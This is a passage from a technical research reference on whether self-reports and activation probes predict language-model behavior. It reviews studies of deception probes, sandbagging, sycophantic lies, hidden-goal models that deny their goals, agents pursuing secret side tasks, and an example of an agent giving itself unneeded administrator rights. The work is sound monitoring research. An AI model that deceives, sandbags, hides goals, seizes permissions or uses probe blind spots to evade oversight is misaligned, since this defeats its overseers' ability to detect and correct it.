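The last two columns help to explain why the link for sycophancy vanished. The models' ratings were fairly stable, so an unreliable questionnaire is unlikely to be the cause. Their behavior was not stable, and in Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 it nearly reversed, with correlations of about −0.9 between the two arrangements. The sycophancy measured in the shared conversation was therefore largely a product of that conversation.

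Models gave way to the user in 55% of cases when they had seen no questionnaire. They almost never did so after rating a policy of independent judgment, but did so 43% of the time after rating a policy of deferring when uncertain. The ratings differed much less between the two policies than the behavior did, so the wording of the questions may have influenced the models more than their own answers did. Even the Big Five questionnaire, which mentions no policy, cut the rate to 17%.

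Self-ratings and behavior can share a cause only if the behavior is stable, but stability doesn't prove that they do, because a model can behave consistently and still describe itself wrongly. Honesty is the best candidate for a shared cause, because both the behavior and its correlation with the ratings partly persisted. However, that result depended on three models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.3 70B had correlations of 0.86 or more in separate conversations, while seven others had 0.15 or less. Over all four tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) still had clearly positive correlations. Qwen3 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

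Separating the conversations hid the model's earlier answers, but it also removed any mention of a policy from the task. The task therefore no longer closely matched a question about following a policy. A model in a new conversation also has no record of any intention it stated earlier, so the separate design tests tendencies stored in the weights but is a poor test of intentions.

### How far to trust the correlations

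Kocielnik and colleagues report that 41 of 77 individual correlations were significant and agreed with theory. Eight of the 41 are negative correlations from the implicit-bias task, which count as agreement because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But people's stated and implicit attitudes usually have a weak positive correlation, about 0.15 to 0.25, so a correlation of −0.59 is not typical of humans.

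A simpler explanation is that the models apparently endorsed unbiased sorting more than quick, intuitive sorting, then sorted by stereotype whichever policy they had rated. The score counts stereotyped sorting as failing to follow the first policy and as following the second. That alone would produce a negative correlation, without any effort to suppress anything. The correlation would still be a useful warning that a model's professed lack of bias can't be trusted, but it isn't evidence that well-matched questions predict behavior.

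On the voluntary tasks, 33 correlations were significantly positive and nine were significantly negative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had some of the most negative, with −0.73 for honesty and −0.40 for the intention to judge independently or defer. An evaluator who relied on those answers would have predicted its behavior less accurately than one who ignored them. These negative correlations are not visible in the average of 0.40, and nothing in the questionnaire shows in advance which models' answers will correlate negatively with their behavior.

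The extreme values in both directions probably have the same cause. For every task except the card game, ratings plotted against behavior form two separate clusters, one for each policy, instead of a continuous trend. The 54 observations are then effectively closer to two, and a line through two points always fits well, whether it slopes up or down. When the analysis accounts for the similarity of observations from the same model, the sycophancy slope could be anywhere between 0.09 and 0.98.

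To remove the effect of a model's general habit of giving high or low ratings, the researchers subtracted the rating of one policy from the rating of the other under each setting, did the same for the behavior, and correlated the differences. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card game but was −0.02 for sycophancy. This check doesn't suit the honesty task, because its two policies (reporting calibrated confidence and keeping confidence stable) aren't opposites. The card game's headline correlation is therefore the best supported of the three, though it is also the smallest.

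Changing the temperature or the seed also changes a model only in small, arbitrary ways. The researchers note that 0.40 is within the human range for intentions and behavior, but the human figures measure differences between people. An evaluator usually wants to know which of several models is more sycophantic. When the researchers compared the 11 models' average ratings with their average behavior, only one of seven slopes for the specific questions was clearly above zero, though 11 models are too few for a firm conclusion.

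Kocielnik and colleagues used 30 short personas, including a youth pastor who plays video games and a former Olympic discus thrower, which should have supplied more meaningful variation. The ratings became more stable across conversations, but the separate-conversation link for honesty fell from 0.53 to 0.38. The link for sycophancy rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and no model regained a link it had lost. These personas may have been irrelevant to the tasks, since being a discus thrower doesn't obviously affect how much someone would defer to users. But the agreeable persona in the earlier study was relevant, and it didn't change sycophancy either.

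### Matching the vocabulary, then the exact items

Two other studies from 2026 help show what kind of matching matters. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) measured habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers, instead of human personality traits. The 25 models answered consistently, and their answers formed five reliable scales. People then rated samples of the models' actual responses on the same five qualities.

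Self-reports correlated with these ratings at only 0.09 on average. Noise in the ratings doesn't explain the low correlation, because correcting for it left four of the five scales near zero. Guardedness, which human raters judged most reliably, had a correlation of −0.14. Verbosity had the highest, 0.40, but with so few models the uncertainty interval includes zero. The self-report items described relevant actions without specifying a situation ("I tend to"), while the behavior came from 20 particular prompts. Using the right vocabulary matches the items to the behavior only partly at best, and here that wasn't enough for self-reports to predict it.

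*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations and asked each model how often it would act in a certain way under different conditions. One evaluation measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each school or university subject. The models' predictions correlated with their measured rates at 0.04 when they were given a general description and at 0.24 when they were shown the exact test items.

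A closer match helped, but apparently not by drawing on anything specific to the model. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model the same items and asked about "capable AI agents in general", its predictions correlated with behavior at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation, 0.35. Seeing the items probably helped the models judge which situations cause trouble for any AI assistant. Asking about the model itself mainly made the predictions more flattering, with predicted rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Kocielnik and colleagues had no such control, so some of the links they found may also reflect general knowledge about AI assistants.

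### What self-reports can and cannot show about probes

None of these questionnaire studies measured a model's activations, so they don't show that a probe would fail where self-reports did. A model may understate its sycophancy while a probe still detects it. Accurate self-reports wouldn't show that a probe works either, because a model can predict its own behavior from general knowledge without containing a direction that a linear probe could find.

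Internal features can influence behavior where a persona prompt has little effect. In *From Representations to Behaviors*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) wrote 500 pairs of reactions for each Big Five trait, with both reactions in a pair responding to the same situation. They then looked for features in an 8-billion-parameter model that responded mainly to one reaction in each pair. Strengthening or weakening these features shifted the model's choices in a separate set of situations and its performance on social tasks. This result comes from interventions on one small model's activations, so it doesn't show that ordinary readings of these features would predict the model's behavior without intervention.

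The control with AI agents in general has a direct counterpart for probes, which is a comparison with a predictor that never sees the model's activations, such as one that uses the simple text features Villuri and colleagues used. If a better-matched probe predicts behavior more accurately, the gain may come from information about the test item that any reader of the prompt would have. The comparison would show whether it does.

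A questionnaire adds text to the conversation, which can prime the model and change the behavior the questionnaire is meant to predict. A researcher can read activations without adding text, so testing behavior in the same conversation is a fairer design for probes than for questionnaires. The prompt can still affect both the probe's reading and the behavior. For example, an instruction to defer to the user would probably raise both the probe's reading for deference and the model's actual deference, even if the model didn't tend to defer in other conversations.

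Unstable behavior limits every kind of measure equally. In the sycophancy task, behavior in the shared conversation correlated at −0.02 with behavior in the separate one, so even a probe that tracked the first perfectly would correlate with the second at −0.02.

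## Writing the specification and matching the target

Before comparing a probe with a behavioral evaluation, a researcher should write down what each one measures. Ajzen and Fishbein designed their four elements for people who answer questionnaires, so the elements need some adapting for language models. The adaptation below is this reference's proposal, not an established standard.

### The four elements for a language model

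The *target* is what the disposition concerns. For power-seeking it might be money, computer access or influence over people. For deception it might be a fact about the world, the model's abilities or a hidden goal. The *action* is what the model does, such as stating a falsehood, leaving something out or running a command. The *context* includes the system prompt, the available tools, any persona the prompt assigns, and whether the model reasons before it answers. The *time* includes the training checkpoint (the saved version of the model) and the token or turn at which the researcher takes the probe reading or scores the action.

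The instructions and scoring rule of a behavioral evaluation usually settle all four elements. For a probe, the researcher has to work them out from the training examples, and it matters how each element varied there:

- If an element was the same in every example, the probe has only been shown to work for that one value.
- If it varied independently of the label, the specification can leave it open, at least within the range the examples covered.
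- If it varied together with the label, it is part of what the probe measures. A probe trained on polite honest answers and rude deceptive ones is partly a rudeness probe.

### An example: a permission the agent does not need

Suppose a researcher trains a "power-seeking" probe by asking a chat model questions such as whether it would like more influence over its users, then contrasting answers in which the model welcomes power with answers in which it declines it. The behavioral test runs the same model as an agent on a server, where it has to repair a backup script. The agent can do this from its ordinary account, and the test records whether it gives itself administrator rights anyway.

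| Element | Probe | Behavioral test | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Power and influence in general | Administrator rights on one server | Yes, general versus specific |
| Action | Writing an answer that welcomes power | Running a command that grants the rights | Yes |
| Context | Chat with no tools and no task | Agent with a command line and a repair task | Yes |
| Time | All tokens of a finished answer | The step at which the agent runs the command | Partly, since the checkpoint is the same |

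One way to fix these mismatches is to narrow the probe. The researcher collects transcripts of agents working on servers and contrasts episodes where the agent takes rights it doesn't need with episodes where it takes none. But a probe could separate these two groups just by detecting administrator commands, so the training and test data also need negative examples in which the agent takes rights the task requires.

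Suppose there are 50 episodes of each kind, and a crude probe outputs 1 whenever an administrator command appears and 0 otherwise. Its AUC is 1 against the episodes without the command, because it ranks every positive case higher. Against the episodes with a legitimate command, its AUC is 0.5, because every comparison is a tie and a tie counts as half. The AUC over both groups together is 0.75, which might still look respectable, so the researcher should report the two comparisons separately.

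Such commands can have legitimate uses. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran three large models on 628 system-administration and programming tasks. Between 3% and 5% of the honest episodes, in which the agent had no hidden instructions, contained a setting that lets a user run any command as administrator without a password. The text of 94 tasks mentions passwordless rights. Whether a step is suspect therefore depends on the task as well as the command. In the backup example, the researcher could confirm that the rights are unnecessary by completing the repair without them before the test.

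The other repair is to keep the general probe and replace the single permission with a behavior battery, a set of varied situations that represents power-seeking as a whole. The agent might also get chances to keep a password after its task ends, raise its own spending limit or persuade a user to give it more authority. Some of the situations should be ordinary chats, because the probe was trained only on chats.

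The researcher can narrow the probe to predict this one act, or broaden the behavioral evaluation to support a claim that the model seeks power in general. Doing both would reverse the mismatch, because the probe would then be specific and the behavioral score general.

### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much the choice of target matters when probing for deception. They filled in the model's answer with the same factual statement under two system prompts, one honest and one deceptive, and trained a linear probe to predict which prompt the model had received. They left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe couldn't just detect whether the statement was true. The generic pair of prompts, taken from earlier work, tells the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person making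 statements about the world.

One study trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied, and the Gemma comparison included only three layers, so the layer may still matter. But the results show that "a deception probe" is an incomplete description unless it includes the prompts used to train the probe.

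To make targeted probes, Natarajan and colleagues had a language model write an honest and a deceptive prompt for each of 16 types from a taxonomy of human deception. For concealment, for example, the honest prompt asks the model to be transparent about the basis for its claims, and the deceptive one tells it to hide how it knows things or omit relevant context. Some types are defined by what the deception is about, such as white lies, which concern an unwelcome truth, and others by what the model does, such as evasion, which is a way of not answering. The researchers then tested the probes on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers that Gemma had generated. Some of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they know.

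| Dataset | Generic probe (AUC) | Best type-specific probe (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The best single probe had a mean AUC of 0.721. The researchers chose it using 150 labeled answers from three of the datasets and left those answers out of the scoring. For the type-specific probes, they ran all of them on each dataset and reported the one with the highest AUC there, so the choice used the same labels as the score. Someone monitoring a new system would not have those labels. The highest of 16 noisy scores also tends to be too high, even if no probe is better than the others. The resulting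 0.797 is therefore a ceiling for these 16 probes, and a researcher who had to pick one in advance should expect a lower score.

When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice of probe was not mostly luck. One dataset, which covers lying about known facts, accounted for about 30% of the total gain over the generic probe. Without it, the average gain would be 0.084 instead of 0.108.

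They also ran a test where they knew the type of deception in advance. For each of the 16 types, they instructed the model either to deceive in that way or not to, using different wording from the training prompts. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about three expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe for 12. These results support matching, but only modestly. Many unmatched probes also did well on some of these datasets, so beating the generic probe doesn't always require the right type. And because the model lied on instruction here, as in the training data, the test is weak evidence about lies that nobody requested.

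The named types are also more specific than what the probes measure. The scores of six probes, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. A researcher who narrows a specification from "deception" to "forgery" may therefore get almost the same measurement as one who narrows it to "white lies".

Even the best type-specific probes scored far below probes trained on part of the test dataset, which reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The probes trained on test data match the test in every element, but they can also exploit quirks of the dataset, so the gap isn't all due to mismatch.

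### The case for one broad probe

Natarajan and colleagues advise organizations to decide which kind of deception worries them and train a probe for it. Hollinsworth and colleagues instead trained broad probes on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data, ranging from short question-and-answer exchanges to deception games and long agent sessions. They tested the probes on agents that had been told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work. Their strongest probes reached an AUC of 0.987 in the SHADE-Arena environments and 0.980 in BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions.

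These results conflict less with the case for matching than they seem to. The FIBS probes are trained on a broad range of data but have a narrow target, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call *knowing falsehoods*, meaning statements the model believes are false. Misleading truths and deceptive intentions don't count.

The probe was trained to detect knowingly false statements, but sabotage is an action, so the researchers added a question after each of the agent's steps, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They filled in the answers "Yes" and "No" separately and took the difference between the probe's readings. If the agent has been working on a hidden task, "No" is a knowing falsehood. Adding the question therefore matches the measurement to the probe's training.

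A more specific question usually worked better. Asking about "a hidden side task" gave the highest AUC for 29 of 36 combinations of model and probe in SHADE-Arena and for 11 of 12 in BashArena. The gain over the question about unrequested actions was at most 0.06 for the three largest models in SHADE-Arena, but reached 0.12 in BashArena. But an evaluator has to suspect a side task to ask about one.

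The collection is large, but it provides only limited evidence that having more families of transcripts helps in itself. When Hollinsworth and colleagues varied the number of families while keeping the number of transcripts fixed, only 16 of 108 comparisons showed a clear gain from more families. With 39,000 transcripts, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the mean AUC by at most 0.005. By contrast, adding transcripts kept improving the probes up to the full training set.

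Some of the advantage may come from the models and the probes. Natarajan and colleagues read one layer of a model with 9 billion parameters. Hollinsworth and colleagues combined several layers of models with hundreds of billions, and two of their four probe designs are far more complex than a linear probe. On Kimi K3, one of the largest open-weight models, those two reached 0.98 in SHADE-Arena and an average of linear probes reached 0.89. On the other large models, the designs differed by 0.05 or less. Every design did much worse on the smallest models. *Did you lie?* (2026) also found that four different lie detectors were more accurate on more capable models, so failures on small models may overstate the problem for large ones.

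Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight models that developers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probe's AUC was above 0.90 for five, but only 0.63 for a model trained to fail mathematics questions in English and not in Spanish. The models' preference between "Yes" and "No" in answer to the follow-up question did about as well as the probe (a median AUC of 0.913 versus 0.908), so here the probe added little to a self-report.

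One of the eight models recommended a fictional cloud company, but only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUC of 0.997. When the prompt described the user as a free customer, the model gave the same denial, and the probe flagged only 2% of cases. The model doesn't act on the goal in that context, and Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that it may not "believe" it has the goal there either. Under a specification that reads only "has a hidden goal", the two kinds of denial would be equivalent.

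### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

Researchers train most deception probes on models instructed to lie, but a monitor mainly needs to catch lies that nobody requested. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) gives an example of how a combined score can mislead. Its detector had an overall AUC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The AUC was 0.90 to 1.00 for lies prompted by an added instruction, but only 0.53 to 0.72 for spontaneous lies. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger one.

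*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found better transfer in Llama 3.1 70B. Probes trained on instructed lies reached an AUC of 0.918 on spontaneous ones, and probes trained on spontaneous lies reached 0.999 on instructed ones. The 0.918 comes from the best-performing choice of token positions, so it is probably somewhat too high. The spontaneous lies also came from scenarios written to give the model an incentive to deceive, which may make them easier to detect than lies in ordinary use.

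Luikham also trained probes to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart. After training on instructed examples, the probes correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. Detecting deception in general transferred fairly well, but identifying its type did not. Narrowing a probe's target can therefore make it less reliable if the training examples come from a different context than the behavior being measured.

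One reason for poor transfer is that training labels often record whether the model was instructed to lie, not whether it lied. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tested probes trained this way on a model's own answers in a game and found that they didn't rank actual lying consistently. Yet the probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the inserted answer made no relevant claim and so couldn't be a lie. They were therefore measuring the instruction in the context. Even a neutral instruction can affect a probe. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that simply asking a model to evaluate correctness changed how well truth probes generalized.

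### Role-play, sandbagging and flattery

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined the same problem with role-play. They had models answer factual questions as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. That is a choice of target, and someone who cares only about intentional deception might reject it.

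On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers came with a character prompt and all the true ones with the usual assistant prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting which prompt was used. When both kinds of answer came with the same character prompt, two probes that had scored 0.86 and 0.90 fell to 0.44 and 0.33.

Another of their tests asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, then compares the answers "(13)" and "[11]". Only the false answer follows the formatting instruction. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test, which suggests that they partly measured instruction-following. The exception ranked answers backwards on other tests. The probe with the largest training set, almost 130,000 responses, scored 0.03.

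von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts and added questions for which the system prompt demanded the wrong answer, so that truth and obedience no longer went together. It scored 0.976 when both answers had the same character prompt. It also scored perfectly on the formatting test, though that is less surprising, because they had designed the training data to remove this very shortcut. For this problem, examples that separated truth from obedience helped where sheer quantity had not.

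Probes have had mixed results in detecting sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), investigators applied probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions to models that secretly underperformed. The probes gave clearly raised readings for one model, Cedar, across many evaluations. For another, Oak, the readings were no higher when it was underperforming than when a password had unlocked its full ability. The investigators didn't trust the probes enough to base their predictions on them, even for Cedar.

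Probes can also fail to detect sycophantic lies. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of true and false statements, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. Each probe worked well on the other four kinds, but the AUC was only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the domains together, including sycophancy, did well on each of them. This shows that a shared direction exists, but not that a broad probe would detect a kind of lie absent from its training data. Ying and colleagues recommend diverse training data but warn that "coverage is never guaranteed".

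Pooling doesn't always help either. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations, omissions or a mixture, and the mixture was not the best choice on any of the four test sets. They trained on only 1,000 of these examples, so a much larger mixture might do better. On one test set, where a model falsely denies knowing something hazardous, most of their probes scored below 0.2. Probes trained on part of that test set reached about 0.95, so the information was present but the low-scoring probes ranked the examples backwards. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) targets lies about knowledge by building its direction from questions the model can answer and questions nobody can.

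The most encouraging transfer result comes from *Rift* (2026), in which a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the prompts had the same format, which the probe may have detected. This result and the small effect of the facts in Natarajan and colleagues' study suggest that a specification can often leave the subject matter open but must define how the lie comes about.

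### A rule for matching the target

A probe's training examples should differ in the act that the behavioral evaluation scores, and in as little else as possible. If something else tends to accompany the act, such as an instruction to lie or an administrator command, the researcher should add examples where one occurs without the other. If the act is known in advance, a targeted probe is the better starting point, as long as its examples come from the same kind of situation as the test. If the act isn't known in advance, a broad probe with a specific follow-up question is a reasonable choice, at least on a large model.

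In either case, the researcher should choose the probe using one set of labeled episodes and report its AUC on another. For the administrator permission, the researcher would use some of the server tasks to choose between the general and the narrowed probe, then test the chosen probe on tasks not used to choose it.

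## Matching the setting and the moment of measurement

A probe with the right target can still fail to match behavior if the researcher reads it in one setting and scores the behavior in another. In the backup example, someone might read a power-seeking probe while the model answers a chat question, then test the model as an agent with tools, a long history and time to reason. Each of these differences tends to produce a distinct pattern in the data.

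| Choice | Example of a mismatch | Likely sign in the data |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Reading without one, behavior under an operator's instructions | Good agreement without the system prompt, poor agreement with it |
| Persona | Reading from the default assistant, behavior in a role | Misconduct differs between roles with the same reading |
| Tools | Reading from chats, behavior from an agent with a command line | The probe still ranks cases well, but all its scores shift, so the old cutoff flags too many or too few |
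| Conversation history | Reading at the first turn, behavior many turns later | Agreement fades, or reverses (AUC below 0.5) on the topic of the conversation |
| Reasoning | Reading with reasoning off, behavior with it on | The reading changes between versions of a model while behavior stays flat |
| Moment | Reading at the end of the prompt, behavior in the final answer | The AUC depends on how many tokens separate the reading from the act |

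Noise or a mislabeled probe can also produce some of these signs. To test whether a mismatch is the cause, researchers can remove it and see whether the probe and the behavioral evaluation agree more closely.

### A change that reasoning kept out of the answers

Kaplan did this for the reasoning setting in October 2026. Kaplan fine-tuned (trained further) two small open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on answers to 6,000 medical questions. Some answers were subtly harmful and the rest were correct. The harmful share ranged from 0% to 100% between versions, while the questions and the amount of training stayed the same. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and a setting turns this off. Llama has no reasoning phase.

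Each version then answered three sets of questions: the self-interest set, a set of the same size about whether the model would accept being stopped or modified by its operator, and 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. *Drift* is the fall in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points, compared with the version trained only on correct advice.

For the null test, every version answered every prompt twice. Across the 40 combinations of version and setting, the two samples differed on self-interest by 0.6 points on average. The difference was statistically significant in two of the 40, about the number expected by chance. With Qwen's reasoning on, the test could reliably detect a drift of about 3 points.

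Kaplan took the internal readings with a method that Nghiem, Ho and colleagues developed for checking models during training (*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, 2026). They used seven trait directions, including power-seeking, honesty and corrigibility (acceptance of correction). To find each direction, they ran the original model on 30 questions under five system prompts that express the trait and five that contradict it, and compared the average activations at the last token of the input. To measure a fine-tuned version, they averaged its activations at the same position over 115 neutral prompts and took the dot product with the direction. Kaplan took these readings with reasoning off and expressed each as a percentage of its full shift, the difference between its values for the 0% and 100% versions.

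| Harmful share of training data | Power-seeking reading, % of full shift | Self-interest drift, reasoning off (% of its full drift) | Self-interest drift, reasoning on (% of its full drift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 4.7 points (11%) | 0.0 points (0%) |
| 50% | 49% | 15.0 points (35%) | 0.9 points (7%) |
| 75% | 71% | 30.4 points (71%) | 1.2 points (10%) |
| 90% | 94% | 36.1 points (84%) | 8.7 points (72%) |
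| 100% | 100% | 42.9 points (100%) | 12.1 points (100%) |

At 75% harmful, the power-seeking reading had made 71% of its full shift, while self-interest had drifted by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, too little to distinguish from zero. The reading came from a model about to answer directly, and the behavior came from a model that had reasoned first, so the gap between them doesn't show that the probe was wrong or that the model represented a tendency it didn't act on. With reasoning off, self-interest in the same model drifted by 30.4 points, also 71% of the full drift in that setting. On medical questions that Kaplan had kept out of the training data, this model gave harmful answers 42% of the time with reasoning off and 2% with it on. Llama drifted by 18.6 points at 75% harmful and 30.6 at 100%, much like Qwen with reasoning off.

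The exact match at 71% is partly luck. Kaplan retested the 75% and 100% versions without reasoning in two later experiments, where the 75% version showed 53% and 59% of the full drift. The readings are also noisy, since two versions trained on the same data with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift. Still, 53% and 59% are much closer to the 71% reading than the 10% measured with reasoning on.

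The agreement is again between versions of a model, not single answers. The match was incomplete because the readings came from neutral prompts and the behavior from questions about extra resources, but the two measures still agreed fairly well.

Kaplan changed the behavioral test to fit the reading but did not try changing the reading to fit the test. Taking a reading at the end of the model's reasoning, just before its answer, would show whether the activations had also moved back toward normal. If they had, mismatch would explain nearly all of the disagreement. If they stayed shifted while the answers remained aligned, this would look more like a dissociation.

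### How much reasoning it takes, and why it works

To find out how much reasoning it takes to hide the drift, Kaplan capped the reasoning at a fixed number of tokens and then made the model answer. For the 75% version, drift fell from 20.9 points with no reasoning to 4.7 points with a cap of 256 tokens, even though the cap cut the reasoning short in 87% of runs. Higher caps hid little more, leaving 1.7 points at 1,024 tokens and 4.4 at 4,096. For the 100% version, a cap of 256 tokens hid about half of the 39.8-point drift, and roughly 16 points remained at the higher caps.

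In the main experiment, Kaplan discarded runs that used up all 8,000 tokens and asked the question again. The capped runs suggest that the longest reasoning goes with somewhat more drift, so discarding those runs may have hidden some of the drift. A test's setting therefore includes how it handles unfinished reasoning.

Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully. In this experiment the 75% version drifted by 22.9 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler and 4.7 with its own reasoning. It is unclear whether the filler helped, because it differed significantly from no reasoning in only one of four comparisons. An earlier attempt used meaningful filler about planning a trip, and most of the answers were about the trip. Even meaningless filler may still affect the answers, as *Not All LLM Reasoning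 is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that some filler tokens carry information about a task's answer in a much larger Qwen model.

Kaplan offers three explanations, which could all be partly right. One, which Kaplan calls *mode mismatch*, is that the medical examples contained no reasoning, so the training mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. This would fit the filler result, if that result is real. Kaplan suggests testing this explanation by adding reasoning to the training examples and checking whether the drift then appears with reasoning on.

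Another possibility is that reasoning lets the model's original safety training override the new tendency, which would explain why real reasoning worked better than filler. The model doesn't seem to have planned misconduct and then covered it up, because an aligned answer followed misaligned reasoning in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version. This check is rough, since Kaplan had validated the AI judge on answers but not on reasoning.

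The remaining explanation is a ceiling effect. Reasoning raised the aligned rate of the 0% version from 87.8% to 96.6%, which leaves less room for versions to differ. With reasoning off, harmful training raised the share of non-aligned answers from 12.2% to 42.6%, which multiplies the odds by about 5.3. If it had multiplied the odds by the same factor with reasoning on, the share would have risen from 3.4% to about 16%, a drift of about 12 points, but Kaplan measured a drift of only 1.2 points. On this assumption, a ceiling could account for more than half of the gap between the two settings, but it would still have left a drift of about 12 points, which the test would easily have detected.

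### Correct advice moved the reading too

One of Kaplan's results counts against the probe, even in the matched setting. Qwen's power-seeking reading rose even when all the advice in the training data was correct, and this rise was about twice the further rise that harmful answers caused. If a monitor compared the all-harmful version with the original model, about two-thirds of the increase in "power-seeking" it found would have nothing to do with harm. But with reasoning off, the correct-advice version gave slightly more aligned answers on self-interest than the original (87.8% versus 82.8%), although this gain disappears when replies that take no position are left out.

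With reasoning off, the correct-advice version's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the original model's, in a comparison Kaplan had not planned in advance. The reading may therefore partly reflect a general weakening of safety training, or just the fact that the model has changed. Either way, the reading is not enough to support the label "power-seeking".

Nghiem and colleagues found something similar with a matched control. They fine-tuned four models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on safe answers to the same prompts. Safe training moved the readings 72% as far as dangerous training did in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. But at most 0.46% of answers were misaligned after safe training, compared with 7.4% to 26.4% after dangerous training.

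The pattern across all seven traits was more informative than the size of the movement. A statistical model using that pattern predicted misalignment rates for the safe versions that were only 21% and 39% of those for the dangerous ones. At a fixed cutoff, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the safe ones. To attribute a change in a reading to harmful content, a researcher should therefore compare it with the change from a matched benign fine-tune, and probably not rely on a single trait.

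An overall behavioral score can also hide changes in individual traits. In a preliminary run on Qwen with reasoning on, Kaplan's overall score for seven dimensions fell by 2.6 points after fully harmful training, within the noise. Self-interest fell by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second drop was borderline. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a similarly narrow effect. Training Llama-3.2-3B on well-behaved examples about privacy led to misaligned answers on 31.2% of privacy questions, while effects on unrelated topics were mostly much smaller. In such cases, a probe reading for one trait could easily disagree with the overall score even if it agreed with the score for the matching dimension.

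Kaplan's study deliberately induced the drift in two models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. It used only one training run for most shares of harmful advice, and AI judges rated its questions as very test-like. Chua and colleagues had earlier found misaligned answers with reasoning on in the larger Qwen3-32B, but they trained it only on all-correct or all-harmful advice. Their finding agrees with Kaplan's result at 100% harmful advice and leaves open whether the effect of a smaller share is also hidden in larger models.

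### Reasoning can push behavior either way

Other studies show that reasoning doesn't reliably make a model safer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of several sizes on 2,000 harmful requests, and reasoning increased harmful answers at every size. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that risk was higher with reasoning in the smallest and largest Qwen3 models and lower in the medium-sized ones. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026), Ri, Panigrahi and Arora compared four models with reasoning on and off. The usual outcome (refusal or compliance) changed for at most 30% of prompts. With reasoning on, none of the four models improved at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

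To correct for a reasoning mismatch, a researcher has to measure both settings, and can't assume that reasoning hides some fixed share of misconduct. For example, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) analyzed model internals with reasoning off to learn why models trust sources with impressive but dubious numbers. It then repeated the behavioral test with reasoning on and off in four models and found the weakness in both settings, which makes it more plausible that the internal analysis also applies to models that reason.

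Switching reasoning off does not always stop a model from reasoning. On a set of competition mathematics problems, *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that Qwen3-8B still wrote 4,062 tokens on average with reasoning off, compared with 11,394 with it on. Anyone who uses "reasoning off" as a matched setting should check that the model answers directly.

### System prompts and roles

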